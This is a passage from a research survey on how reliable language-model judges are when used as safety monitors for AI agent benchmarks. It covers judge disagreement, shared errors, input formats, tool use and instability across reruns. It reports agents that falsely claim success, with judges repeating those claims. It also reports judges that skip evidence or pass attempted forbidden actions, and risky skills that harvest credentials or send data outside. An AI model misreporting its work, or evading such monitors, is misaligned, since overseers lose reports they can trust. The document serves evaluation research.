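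Agents' runs produce files and logs, and some benchmarks use a judge that is itself an agent and has to look through them. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkillRisk*, built such a test from 263 risky "skills" found in public marketplaces. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular job. These ones had harmful side effects, such as collecting credentials or sending data to an outside server. The judge receives the run's logs and output files in a folder and decides whether the agent attempted a dangerous action. Three judges labelled four models' runs on the 124 tasks in which the danger depends on context:

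| Target model | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 25.8% | 21.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 33.1% | 25.8% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 33.9% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.1% | 38.7% | 33.1% |

All three judges put the same two models in the safer half. But Gemini 3 Flash reversed the order of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both replacement judges eliminated the five-point lead that Claude Opus 4.6 had over GLM 5.1 under the original judge.

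Much of the disagreement arose because the Gemini judge often did not check what the agent had done. In 64.5% of its completed calls, it used no tools, so it based its verdict only on the instructions and the task description, without opening any record of the agent's actions. Its verdicts matched those of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the benchmark's usual judge, on 78.5% of runs on average. A judge that always answered "safe" would have matched on about 65%, because the usual judge passed about that share of these runs. Agreement was substantially higher on the calls where the Gemini judge used its tools.

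The swap changed the program running the judge as well as the model, because the Gemini judge ran inside Gemini CLI, Google's command-line program for agents. That program may have caused some of the failure. Anyone who runs an agent as a judge can count its tool calls, and leaderboards should exclude verdicts reached without any.

The attack success rates don't show how many individual verdicts changed. On GPT-5.4's runs, the Gemini judge and the usual judge disagreed on about 25 verdicts, but the number of successful attacks rose by only three because about 14 verdicts changed to success and 11 changed to failure. Errors that cancel out have little effect on a leaderboard, but they matter a great deal to someone who uses the same judge to decide which runs a person should review.

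Liu and colleagues reviewed the disagreements by hand and mostly blamed the replacement judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 often passed runs in which the agent had tried a forbidden action and the sandbox (the isolated test environment) had blocked or faked the result, although attempts count under the judging instructions. The team kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini because it was the most literal of the three. This is a reasonable choice, but a review of disagreements can't find runs that all the judges got wrong. The top ranks also look sensitive to the choice of judge. The GLM 5.1 configuration in the table ranks sixth of 15 on the full benchmark, with ten more flagged runs than the leader, Claude Opus 4.6. On the 124 rejudged tasks alone, switching to the Gemini judge lowered GLM 5.1's total of flagged runs by 14 and the leader's by eight.

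### Do judges favour their own model family?

A judge might be lenient towards models from its own developer because their phrasing or reasoning is familiar. A test of whether a Gemini judge favors a Gemini model has to compare its scores with those that other judges, or preferably people, give the same outputs, and with the scores it gives other developers' models. A good score alone doesn't show leniency, since it may be accurate.

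By that standard the evidence is weak and mixed. In the robot test, the Gemini-3.7-Flash judge raised Gemini-3.8-Flash's score by 1.5 points on both sets of tasks, the largest rise it gave any model. But the Claude Sonnet 5 judge lowered Claude-Opus-5.5's score by 1.2 and 1.5 points, at least as much as it lowered any other model's. In the skills test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped places under a Gemini judge, but this is weak evidence of favouritism. The Gemini model's rate fell by 8 points, while the rate for GLM 5.1, which comes from an unrelated developer, fell by 11.

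UniSAFE is the best of these tests for detecting favouritism because its three judges come from the same families as the three human-rated target systems. On the six tasks that all three targets support, GPT-5 Nano rated GPT-5 about 0.10 lower than people did (lower means safer) and rated the other two slightly higher. Favouritism could produce this pattern, but so could a tendency to spread ratings more widely than people do. The other two judges showed little sign of favouritism. In multi-turn image editing, the Gemini judge ranked Gemini-2.5 as the least safe of the ten models, whereas the other two judges placed it sixth and seventh.

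These effects are too small to explain most of the reversals above, though a bias of a point or two would matter between close competitors. The risk is probably greater when developers train a model against a judge from its own family, because training can amplify a preference the two share. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to talk with simulated dementia patients and used a much larger Qwen model to judge the training conversations. A conversation with a safety violation lost all credit for good care. For the published scores, the paper switched to Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, to rule out any effect of similarities in style within the Qwen family.

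The Claude judge found violations in 2.1% of the trained model's test conversations, compared with 7.6% for the best competing training method and 22.4% for the original model. Adding the safety veto alone to the competing method cut its rate to 2.8%, so most of the safety gain seems to come from training on the Qwen judge's verdicts. The gain persisted under a judge from another model family, which is good evidence that the model did not merely learn the Qwen judge's quirks. But both judges checked for the same four kinds of violation, such as endorsing something unsafe or coercing an agitated patient, and both could miss harmful conduct outside those definitions.

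### Why agreement is not accuracy

If a run has a correct label and two judges disagree about whether it was safe, one of them must be wrong. Their error rates therefore add up to at least the share of runs on which they disagree, which is 21.5% for the Gemini judge and the usual judge in the skills test. The total could be higher, because both judges may be wrong on runs where they agree.

High agreement can even be a bad sign. Suppose three judges each mislabel 10% of runs and a majority vote settles the verdict:

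| How the judges' errors overlap | Any two judges agree on | The majority is wrong on |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 82% of runs | 2.8% of runs |
| All three are wrong together on 6% of runs, and otherwise err independently | 92% | 6.5% |
| All three are always wrong on the same runs | 100% | 10% |

Every judge in the table is 90% accurate. As their errors overlap more, the judges agree more often and their vote becomes less useful. If a benchmark reported only the agreement rate, the panel with the least useful vote would look best.

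UniSAFE's Gemini and Qwen judges come from different developers, but they departed from the human ratings in much the same way. The Gemini judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.949 and the Qwen judge's at 0.961. If their departures had been independent, the two judges' ratings would have correlated with each other at about 0.949 × 0.961, or 0.91, but the actual correlation was 0.989. Their errors therefore appear to overlap heavily. Random noise in the human ratings would produce some of this excess, so it doesn't prove that the judges were wrong.

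The judges were also consistently more lenient than the human raters about text, but not about images. For each of the nine combinations of target system and text task, the three judges' average rating was below the human average, and in seven of the nine every judge was below it. This affects one of the benchmark's main findings, that models are less safe when they produce images. By the human ratings, Gemini-2.5's average risk was only about 0.09 higher for images than for text, and Qwen's was the same for both. By the judges' ratings, the difference was about 0.3 for each. GPT-5 had a clear difference by both measures, 0.34 by the human ratings and 0.55 by the judges'. The three judges would have agreed with one another about the size of these differences, and the order of the three target systems would not have revealed the problem.

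Judges can also share errors because they share instructions. Jia and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write most of their scenarios, play the attacker and act as the main judge. The other three judges applied the criteria written into the same scenarios. If a criterion misses a kind of harm, four judges that apply it faithfully will all miss that harm and agree with each other.

Pairs of human annotators labelled 160 runs and agreed with each other on 80.0%. GPT-5.4 matched individual human labels at a similar rate, 78.1%, but this doesn't show that it judges as well as a person. On the 32 runs where the two annotators disagreed, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so the judge scores 50% whatever it decides. The 128 runs on which they agreed are a better test, and GPT-5.4 contradicted them on 19 of these, or 15%. Some of those 19 may be human mistakes, but adding more language-model judges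 would not settle which.

Jia and colleagues' simulated tools record every call an agent makes to a forbidden tool. This record agreed with each judge on about 81% to 85% of runs, slightly less than the judges agreed with one another. It misses unsafe conduct that involves no forbidden call, and it sometimes flags a call that the judges rated harmless in context. These weaknesses differ from a language model's, so a ranking found in both the tool record and the judges' verdicts has stronger support than one based only on agreement among four judges. The tool record and the judges gave similar overall rankings of the agents.

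### Panels and combination rules

The usual remedy for an unreliable judge is a panel, because averaging or voting removes errors peculiar to one judge. In UniSAFE, individual judges sometimes ranked the seven tasks differently from people, while the average of the three judges matched the human ranking. But the panel's ratings correlated only slightly better with human ratings than the Qwen judge's did alone (0.962 versus 0.961), as one would expect if the remaining errors were largely shared.

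Choosing panel members from different developers is sensible but doesn't ensure independence. The two UniSAFE judges with the most similar ratings came from Google and Alibaba. A better guide would be how often candidates make the same mistakes on a set of runs labelled by people. A slightly less accurate judge may improve a panel more than a third strong judge that makes the same mistakes as the other two. Independence helps only if the judge is reasonably accurate, though, because a judge that skips the evidence files also makes different mistakes.

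The rule for combining verdicts also affects the reported rate of harm. Suppose three judges each flag 90% of unsafe runs and 5% of safe ones, with independent errors, and the target model's true harmful rate is 10%. With the same runs and judges, the reported rate is 22.8% if one flag is enough to count a run as unsafe, 10.4% under a majority vote, and 7.3% if all three judges must flag it. If the judges' error rates are the same for every target model, though, all three rules keep the models in their true order. The choice of rule can then depend on whether missed harm or false alarms are worse.

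Where the judges' error rates do differ between target models, the rule for combining their verdicts can decide the ranking. In multi-turn image editing, the three UniSAFE judges gave SEED-X attack success rates of 2.2%, 27.6% and 39.0%, which Lee and colleagues average to 23.0%. GPT-5's rates were 34.1%, 28.5% and 31.3%, averaging 31.3%, so SEED-X ranks as safer. If all three judges had to flag an image, SEED-X's rate would be at most 2.2%, the Gemini judge's rate. If one flag were enough, its rate would be at least 39.0%, and GPT-5 could rank as safer if its judges mostly flagged the same images. The 23.0% average is not close to any of the three rates for SEED-X. The most important thing for readers to know about that model is that the judges disagreed, which only the separate rates show.

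## Experiments that change what the judge is shown

A judge can catch a fault only if what it is shown contains evidence of that fault. In the invented caterer run, the final reply showed no sign of the violation, so a judge shown only that reply could not have detected it, even with a better backbone. Because the observation format limits which faults a judge can catch, it can also change how agents rank on a leaderboard if they tend to commit different kinds of fault.

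### What each format can reveal

Studies commonly use six formats for what the judge is shown, often in combination. Judges of web agents, for example, usually get the actions and reasoning from every step plus a screenshot or accessibility tree of the final page.

| Format | What the judge receives | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reply | The request and the agent's last message | Harmful text, unfinished work | Anything the agent did but did not mention |
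| Actions and reasoning | A log of each step and the agent's stated reasons | Skipped checks, unrequested actions | Actions whose effect differed from the agent's description |
| Captions | Another model's description of the screen | Broad changes to a page | Details that the captioning model omitted or got wrong |
| Screenshots | Images of the screen | Wrong item selected, harmful pictures | Hidden settings, text outside the visible area |
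| Accessibility tree | A text list of buttons, labels and fields | Exact values in forms, hidden attributes | The content of images, visual layout |
| Live access | Tools for inspecting files, databases or applications after the run | A wrong final state, whatever the agent said about it | Harm that the final state does not show |

Live access gives a judge good evidence of outcomes, but not always of how the agent acted. In the caterer run, the bank's records would show the fraudulent payee, but the judge would need the log to see that the agent never asked the user.

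### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

Testing a format for showing runs to a judge requires knowing which runs are faulty. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, avoided human labelling by adding faults to correct runs. In the correct runs, a script handles refund requests at a simulated support desk, following a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, refund the authorised amount or escalate the case, and reply. A program then makes one change to a correct run and replays it in the simulation, which generates every tool result. The change might delete the eligibility check, refund the full price despite a restocking fee, or add an invented promise to the reply. The set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

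For four of the six types, the agent's reply is identical to the one in the clean parent. Qwen2.5-14B, shown only the request and the reply, still flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, depending on the type. It can't have detected any of them, because its input was the same with and without the fault. Mohammadi exposes this with a measure called paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

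For each of the four types, the result was zero.

The measure resembles Youden's index, which also subtracts the false-alarm rate from recall, but it takes the false-alarm rate from matched runs. The reply-only judge flagged 33% of clean runs overall, including 13 of the 17 full-price refunds (76%) but none of the 50 runs in which the agent correctly escalated an expired, non-refundable or mismatched order. Two of the fault types can occur only where a refund is due, and the judge's recall on them was 74% and 76%. Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate would have credited the judge with more than 40 points of detection on each type, even though it flagged clean full-price refunds about as often.

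Sorting faults by their consequences doesn't solve the problem either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome, such as an excessive refund, and 45% of those that did not. The 84% overstates how many serious faults the judge catches. After pairing, the two figures fall to 39 and 5 points, all from the two fault types that changed the reply.

When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. (With only 100 clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.) But it caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises. It caught all eight that used a sentence about a voucher, but only one of the 42 that used the other three sentences. In one run, the reply mentioned cancelling a subscription that appeared nowhere else in the record. The judge had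 the evidence it needed to catch this but did not compare the reply with it. It went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and gave its verdict a confidence of 92%.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, got the same full record and the same instructions, and flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It illustrates how badly the usual scores can rank judges:

| Judge | Recall | False alarms on clean runs | F1 | Paired discrimination |
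|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, all steps | 86% | 0% | 0.92 | +0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all steps | 99% | 100% | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| Fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 0.80 | +0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.71 | +0.16 |

The 8B judge ranks second by F1, ahead of a set of fixed rules that never raised a false alarm. Three-quarters of the test runs are faulty, so a judge that always answered "faulty" would have an F1 of 0.86. The 8B model made some use of the record, since it named the right step in 222 of its 297 detections. But its yes-or-no verdict, which is all a leaderboard would use, contained almost no information. Mohammadi tried only one prompt, so the cause could be the prompt or the model's limited ability.

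### Separating the view from the instruction

The two Qwen judges differed in what they had to do as well as in what they saw. Mohammadi therefore ran all four combinations on the same 300 faults, with enough extra clean runs to give every fault its parent:

| Judge sees | Judge's task | False alarms on 141 clean runs | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed |
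|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Assess the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| All steps | Assess the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

No instruction could make up for missing steps, but once the judge was shown the steps, the instruction accounted for a further 0.31. A judge told to fault only the reply still flagged all 100 runs in which the agent skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 runs with an invented product code and 6 of the 50 in which the agent looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy. For faults that did change the reply, adding the steps made no measurable difference. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would have attributed the whole gain to the format.

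These runs also tested the judges' stability by accident, because Mohammadi had moved to a newer version of Ollama, the program that runs the model, since the original experiment. The model's weights, the prompt and the temperature of zero (a setting that minimises randomness) were unchanged. Even so, the reply-only judge repeated only 289 of its 400 original verdicts, and its recall on the four hidden fault types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The judge that saw and checked every step repeated 392 of its 400 verdicts.

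The reply-only judge's paired discrimination was zero both before and after the update, so it was guessing about hidden faults both times. The update changed how often it guessed "faulty". Tiny numerical differences can probably change a verdict much more easily when no evidence supports it. This is one model on one task, but it suggests that a routine software update could change a leaderboard if its judge is shown too little.

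Showing the judge the full record did not give better results in every comparison. When Qwen2.5-14B played the support agent itself for 60 runs, 13 failed the fixed rules, always because the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13, and the step-checking judge flagged 6. Of the 47 runs that passed the rules, the reply-only judge flagged 18 and the step-checking judge flagged 4. Unfinished work often shows in the reply, but the step-checking judge, while checking the procedure, took some of these replies for complete answers. The sample is small, the same model acted as agent and judge, and the rules miss two types of fault. Still, the value of a format depends on which faults agents actually commit, and tests with injected faults cannot show that.

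### Trees and screenshots for web agents

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) used real agents' failures, drawn from 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. Six experts labelled each run for whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. Only the side-effect label is close to safety, but the success labels are still useful for comparing input formats. Each judge saw the request, the agent's actions and its reasoning, plus either the accessibility tree or a screenshot of the final page.

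Here "success" is the positive class, so low precision means that many of the runs the judge accepted were failures.

| Judge | Precision, tree | Precision, screenshot | Recall, tree | Recall, screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 68.1% | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 69.4% | 81.6% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 64.5% | 89.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 64.5% | 86.1% | 78.3% |

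GPT-4o's precision is 1.0 points higher than Claude's with the tree and 1.3 points lower with the screenshot. These gaps amount to a handful of verdicts, too few to show that the ranking depends on the format. The published success rates imply at least 250 successful runs among the 1,106 in the test set, so each judge must have accepted at least about 270. That puts the standard error of each precision between two and three points. Because both judges labelled the same runs, the error in the gap between them is somewhat smaller, but even if 80% of the runs they accepted were the same, it would be nearly two points.

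Every judge's recall was 3 to 8 points lower with the screenshot. The choice of measure changed the ranking much more than the format did. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest recall and Claude the lowest in both formats, almost the opposite of the order by precision.

In an older judge design that also ran on GPT-4o, replacing the final screenshot with another model's description of it barely changed precision, from 67.6% to 67.7%. A third design gave Llama 3.3 a summary of the changes at every step, and its precision was only 52.5%, compared with 67.7% for a design in which the same model read the final tree. But the two designs also used different prompts and different ways of turning an answer into a verdict, so the summaries may not have caused the lower precision.

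For side effects, the format seems to matter enormously. Lù and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with four versions of the input:

| Added to the actions and reasoning | Recall of side effects | Precision | Share of all runs flagged (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.4% | 7.2% | 69% |
| Tree | 70.8% | 7.2% | 64% |
| Screenshot | 31.9% | 6.6% | 32% |
| Both | 31.9% | 6.5% | 32% |

Recall was higher with the tree than with the screenshot, and higher still with nothing added, but the low precision in the last column makes recall a poor basis for choosing a safety monitor here. The recall figures fit a total of 72 runs with side effects, or about 6.5% of the test set. Precision was 7%, barely above that share, so the judge flagged runs almost regardless of whether they had side effects. With the tree, it flagged 71% of the runs with side effects and about 64% of the rest. With the screenshot,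 it flagged 32% and 31%. Recall fell with the screenshot because the judge flagged fewer runs of every kind. Even the seven-point difference between the two flagging rates with the tree could be chance, given only 72 runs with side effects.

Newer judges do better, but not well enough to rely on. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 18 judges on 292 of these runs, shown as text with the final tree and no screenshots. Four were general-purpose models, and the other 14 were "decision models", which return probabilities for set questions without writing text. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 89% precision on success but recognised only 54% of the successes. No language-model judge in the 2025 tests had reached 70% precision.

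The four general-purpose models had F1 scores of 27% to 34% at detecting side effects. Most of the decision models scored lower, and one of them, Kev-4B, never flagged any. Flagging every run would score about 12%, roughly what GPT-4o mini achieved in 2025, so the newer judges have some ability to detect them. But only 19 of the 292 runs had side effects, which is too few to rank the judges. Among the general-purpose models, Claude Haiku 5.5 came first on side effects and last at telling successful runs from failures, but one or two verdicts could change its place on side effects. All 18 judges saw the same text, so the results can't show whether screenshots would have helped.

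### When the judge believes the agent

The log that shows a judge what an agent did also contains the agent's own account of it. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The Qwen2.5-VL agent opened a product from the first row and wrote that it was the right one. A GPT-4o judge that could not see the layout accepted this claim. In another run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

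If some agents give misleading accounts more often than others, the judge's errors will differ between agents, which is how a ranking reverses. The WebArena results, from one of the five benchmarks, show such a reversal:

| Agent | Success rate, experts | Success rate, GPT-4o judge with tree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | +9.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | +7.7 points |
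| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | +5.2 points |

The judge gave Qwen2.5-VL about twice as much undeserved credit as any other agent, and so ranked it above GPT-4o, contrary to the experts' labels. The agent's misleading reasoning is a plausible explanation, but it is unproven because Lù and colleagues did not count how often it was the cause, and each rate rests on fewer than 80 tasks. WebArena's own fixed rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o. Misleading reasoning does not affect these rules, but they reject correct answers for trivial differences in wording.

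Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge would protect against false claims, but it would also remove evidence of intent, which some benchmarks need. *JUST DO IT!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) introduces BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 desktop tasks that an agent should question before carrying out. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and an agent that picks one by its name can end up deleting every file. The judge decides separately whether the agent pursued its goal blindly and whether it completed the harmful action, because a weak agent may intend the action and fail.

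Shayegani and colleagues used o4-mini as the judge and showed it the agent's reasoning, its actions and the accessibility tree at every step. They chose this format because it agreed best with human labels, matching them on 45 of 48 runs (93.75%). The published precision (0.909) and recall (1.0) for blind goal pursuit fit only one set of counts: 30 runs correctly flagged, 15 correctly passed and three wrongly flagged. These counts give a Cohen's kappa of 0.862.

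The 93.75% agreement is good, but 48 runs are too few to rank formats reliably. Each verdict changes agreement by 2.1 points, so a format that scored six points lower would differ by only three verdicts. The 95% interval around the winning result runs from about 83% to 99%. That result is probably also slightly too high, because the format was chosen for its agreement with these same labels. All 48 runs came from GPT-4.1, so the check can't show whether the judge is harsher on some of the benchmark's nine agents than on others. Such a difference could affect the leaderboard, where the two safest agents, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, are only two tasks apart.

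### Judges that look up their own evidence

A benchmark can give the judge tools and let it decide what to inspect, instead of choosing a format in advance. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on long desktop tasks. People wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out both, with a median of 121 steps per recording. Matching a recording with the other instruction in its pair gives a run that looks competent but violates the request. In one example, the user asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting the logo exactly as asked.

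A direct judge received a single request containing every action and a reduced screenshot of each step. An agentic judge could open the log and any of the full screenshots. Eight models served as both kinds of judge on the 528 hardest cases. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid runs accepted and the share of invalid runs rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Direct judge | Agentic judge |
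|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5% | 49.4% |

Tools raised the scores of four models and lowered the scores of the other four. Seven of the 28 pairs of models changed order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.5. The largest change was between GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B. GPT-5.5 was 9 points behind as a direct judge and 10.5 points ahead as an agentic judge. The standard error of each score is less than two points, so this change is far too big to be chance, unlike the swap between GPT-4o and Claude on web tasks.

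The choice of cases may have exaggerated this pattern a little. Lù and colleagues selected the hardest cases based on the mistakes of three open-weight agentic judges, one of them an earlier Qwen model, which could put other agentic Qwen judges at a disadvantage. But the pattern also appears on the 683 easier cases, where tools lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's score from 96.0% to 93.6% and raised GPT-5.5's from 84.4% to 92.6%. As direct judges, Qwen also received screenshots merged four to an image, while GPT-5.5 received them separately.

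A judge with access to all the evidence may not look at all of it. GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per run and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 30. Gemma 4 31B opened only one, the minimum the prompt required, and scored 13 points lower than it did as a direct judge. The Gemini judge in OpenSkillRisk likewise skipped the evidence files. The screenshots are essential on these tasks. A judge given the instruction and the action log but no screenshots reached only 57.7%, and one given the instruction and only the final screenshot reached 49.1%, no better than guessing.

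Side effects were again the hardest kind of failure. In 232 of the full benchmark's cases, the person achieved the goal but also did something harmful or costly that nobody had requested, such as posting an update to a channel for all staff. GPT-5.5 rejected these runs and named the right reason 24% of the time, and no other agentic judge exceeded 12%. These figures understate detection because judges get no credit for rejecting a run for the wrong reason. Claude Opus 4.7, however, accepted the staff-channel run outright.

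*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges stronger tools. Its 516 runs cover web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the computer was restored to its state at the end of the run so the judge could open the file or query the database directly. Tools raised average F1 across the seven groups of tasks from 59% to 72% for GPT-5 mini and from 64% to 77% for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek with tools scored slightly higher than the best model without them, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75%.

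As in the web-agent tests, the positive class is success, so part of the F1 gain doesn't reflect better detection of failures. With tools, DeepSeek's F1 on file tasks rose from 60% to 73% because it wrongly rejected 9% of successful runs instead of 30%. It accepted about half of the failed runs with or without tools, so a judge used to find harm would have gained almost nothing. Tools did help GPT-5 mini catch failures on spreadsheet tasks, where the share of failed runs it accepted fell from 37% to 9%.

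In every group of tasks, at least 73% of DeepSeek's remaining errors came after it had found the evidence, when it misread a tool's output or reasoned badly from correct information. One task required moving all files with duplicate content into a folder, but the agent left one copy of each behind. The judge confirmed this and recognized that a strict reading of the task didn't allow it, but accepted the run anyway because the agent's interpretation was "defensible".

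Even a judge with live access has to read the screen in some form, and the best form varied by file type. For presentations, the accessibility tree did about as well as the tree and screenshots together. Screenshots alone were best for text documents, and the combination was best for spreadsheets. Each group had only 24 to 42 runs, so the order could easily change. Still, as with web tasks, adding more information did not reliably improve the judge.

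### Whether looking up evidence steadies the ranking

There is some evidence that judges agree more when they can all check the facts. Shi and colleagues tested four more models on three groups of tasks, and tools raised 11 of the 12 scores. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks, which fell from 70% to 63%. The gap between the best and worst judge shrank from 38 points to 12 on presentations and from 8 to 3 on broad web searches. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first of the four in every comparison, with and without tools.

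But smaller gaps also make the rankings below first place easier to change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second place to last on presentations even though its score rose. In AgentHorizon, the gap between the best and worst judge did not shrink, because tools helped some of the weaker models and hurt others.

When judges have tools, the ranking can also change with the harness, the program that runs a model as an agent and manages its tools. GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% in Codex and 77.2% in OpenCode, ahead of Qwen 3.6 27B in both. Qwen scored 71.6% and 70.4% in those two harnesses but 51.2% in a third, OpenHands, which would have moved it from third to sixth among the eight models in the table. In AJ-Bench, giving GPT-5 mini tools raised its F1 on broad web searches from 61% to 66% in the benchmark's usual framework but lowered it to 51% in an alternative called ReAct.

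The harness had a different effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When Lù and colleagues ran it in four harnesses on the hard cases, its balanced accuracy stayed between 46% and 52%, close to guessing, but the share of valid runs it accepted ranged from 25% to 59%. As with the reply-only judge after the Ollama update, the harness changed how often the judge reported a failure without making it better at recognising one.

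## Experiments that change the judge's instructions or repeat the same run

A safety judge can reverse its verdict when someone rewords its instructions or just runs it again, even if the model, the record and the software stay the same. Researchers need to measure how much verdicts vary between identical runs before they measure the effect of rewording, or they will attribute to the wording changes that would have happened anyway.

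### Repeating the same run

One avoidable cause of variation is the temperature setting. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) found that aisev, the open-source safety-testing software of Japan's AI safety institute, called its judge without setting a temperature. The provider therefore applied its default of 1.0, at which a model picks its words partly at random. For some borderline items, two identical runs gave different verdicts about half the time.

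At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the most probable word, but verdicts still vary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In Tamba's tests, verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed even when the model could use only the most probable word at each step. Because the items were borderline, these tests don't show how often verdicts change in general. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature of zero.

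The remaining variation probably comes from how providers run their models. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order slightly changes the rounding, which can change the next word when two words are almost equally probable. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measured this effect in answers to graded tests. Restarting the server changed 24.6% of the texts but only 1.4% of the grades, and a "batch-invariant" mode, which makes the arithmetic independent of batch size, removed both changes. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested batch-invariant arithmetic with a judge on their own server. It helped while the server was quiet, but under load disagreement rose 8.4-fold, to about the level of commercial services.

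### What reruns do to a leaderboard

Random changes in verdicts mostly cancel out in an average. If a judge calls a particular run unsafe with probability a, two verdicts on it disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), which is twice the variance of one verdict. So if two reruns of the judge disagree on a share d of n runs, and the changes are independent, the standard error that this inconsistency adds to the harmful-response rate is √(d / 2n). With 5% disagreement on 200 runs, that is 1.1 percentage points. The total sampling error for an agent with a harmful rate of 12% is about 2.3 points, so the judge's inconsistency accounts for only about a quarter of the variance, and the rest comes from which 200 runs were sampled.

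Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found a similar division on leaderboards of general answer quality. Four judges each assessed the same answers from ten models ten times at temperature zero. Depending on the judge and the benchmark, two reruns disagreed about an answer between 0.13% of the time (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 9.7% of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The top model never changed under any judge. Many lower positions were uncertain, but mostly because the benchmarks contain a limited number of prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on the Arena-Hard leaderboard were too close to separate statistically, and removing the judge's inconsistency from the calculation did not change that number.

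Even a very consistent judge can rank closely matched models differently when the same run is repeated. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed almost none of its verdicts, but its top five on Arena-Hard differed in at least 36% of pairs of reruns because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51% of pairs.

*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark of multi-turn conversations about images, had its judge score the same outputs three times. The scores varied much less between runs than between models. This is reassuring about the benchmark's averages, but it is weak evidence that single verdicts are stable. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning an unchanged Arena-Hard judge moved the total score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts.

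### The 0.40 correlation between repeat runs

Zhu and Zhang report a much more alarming figure, a median Spearman correlation of 0.40 between the first and second ranking when their judge repeated a set of rankings. They had required 0.90 in advance. Their summary mentions leaderboards in its first sentence, but the judge was ranking something quite different, so the figure does not measure the reliability of a leaderboard.

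For each arithmetic task, a model wrote four solutions. The judge saw part or all of each solution and estimated the probability that its final answer would be correct. Zhu and Zhang then ranked the four solutions by these estimates. In about 84% of the tasks, the solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so there was usually nothing to rank. The two closest estimates in a group typically differed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while an estimate typically changed by 0.007 when the run was repeated. So although the estimates were quite stable, their order was close to random. Averaging more samples would barely have helped, since the median correlation rose only to 0.57 in a simulation with 500 samples for each estimate.

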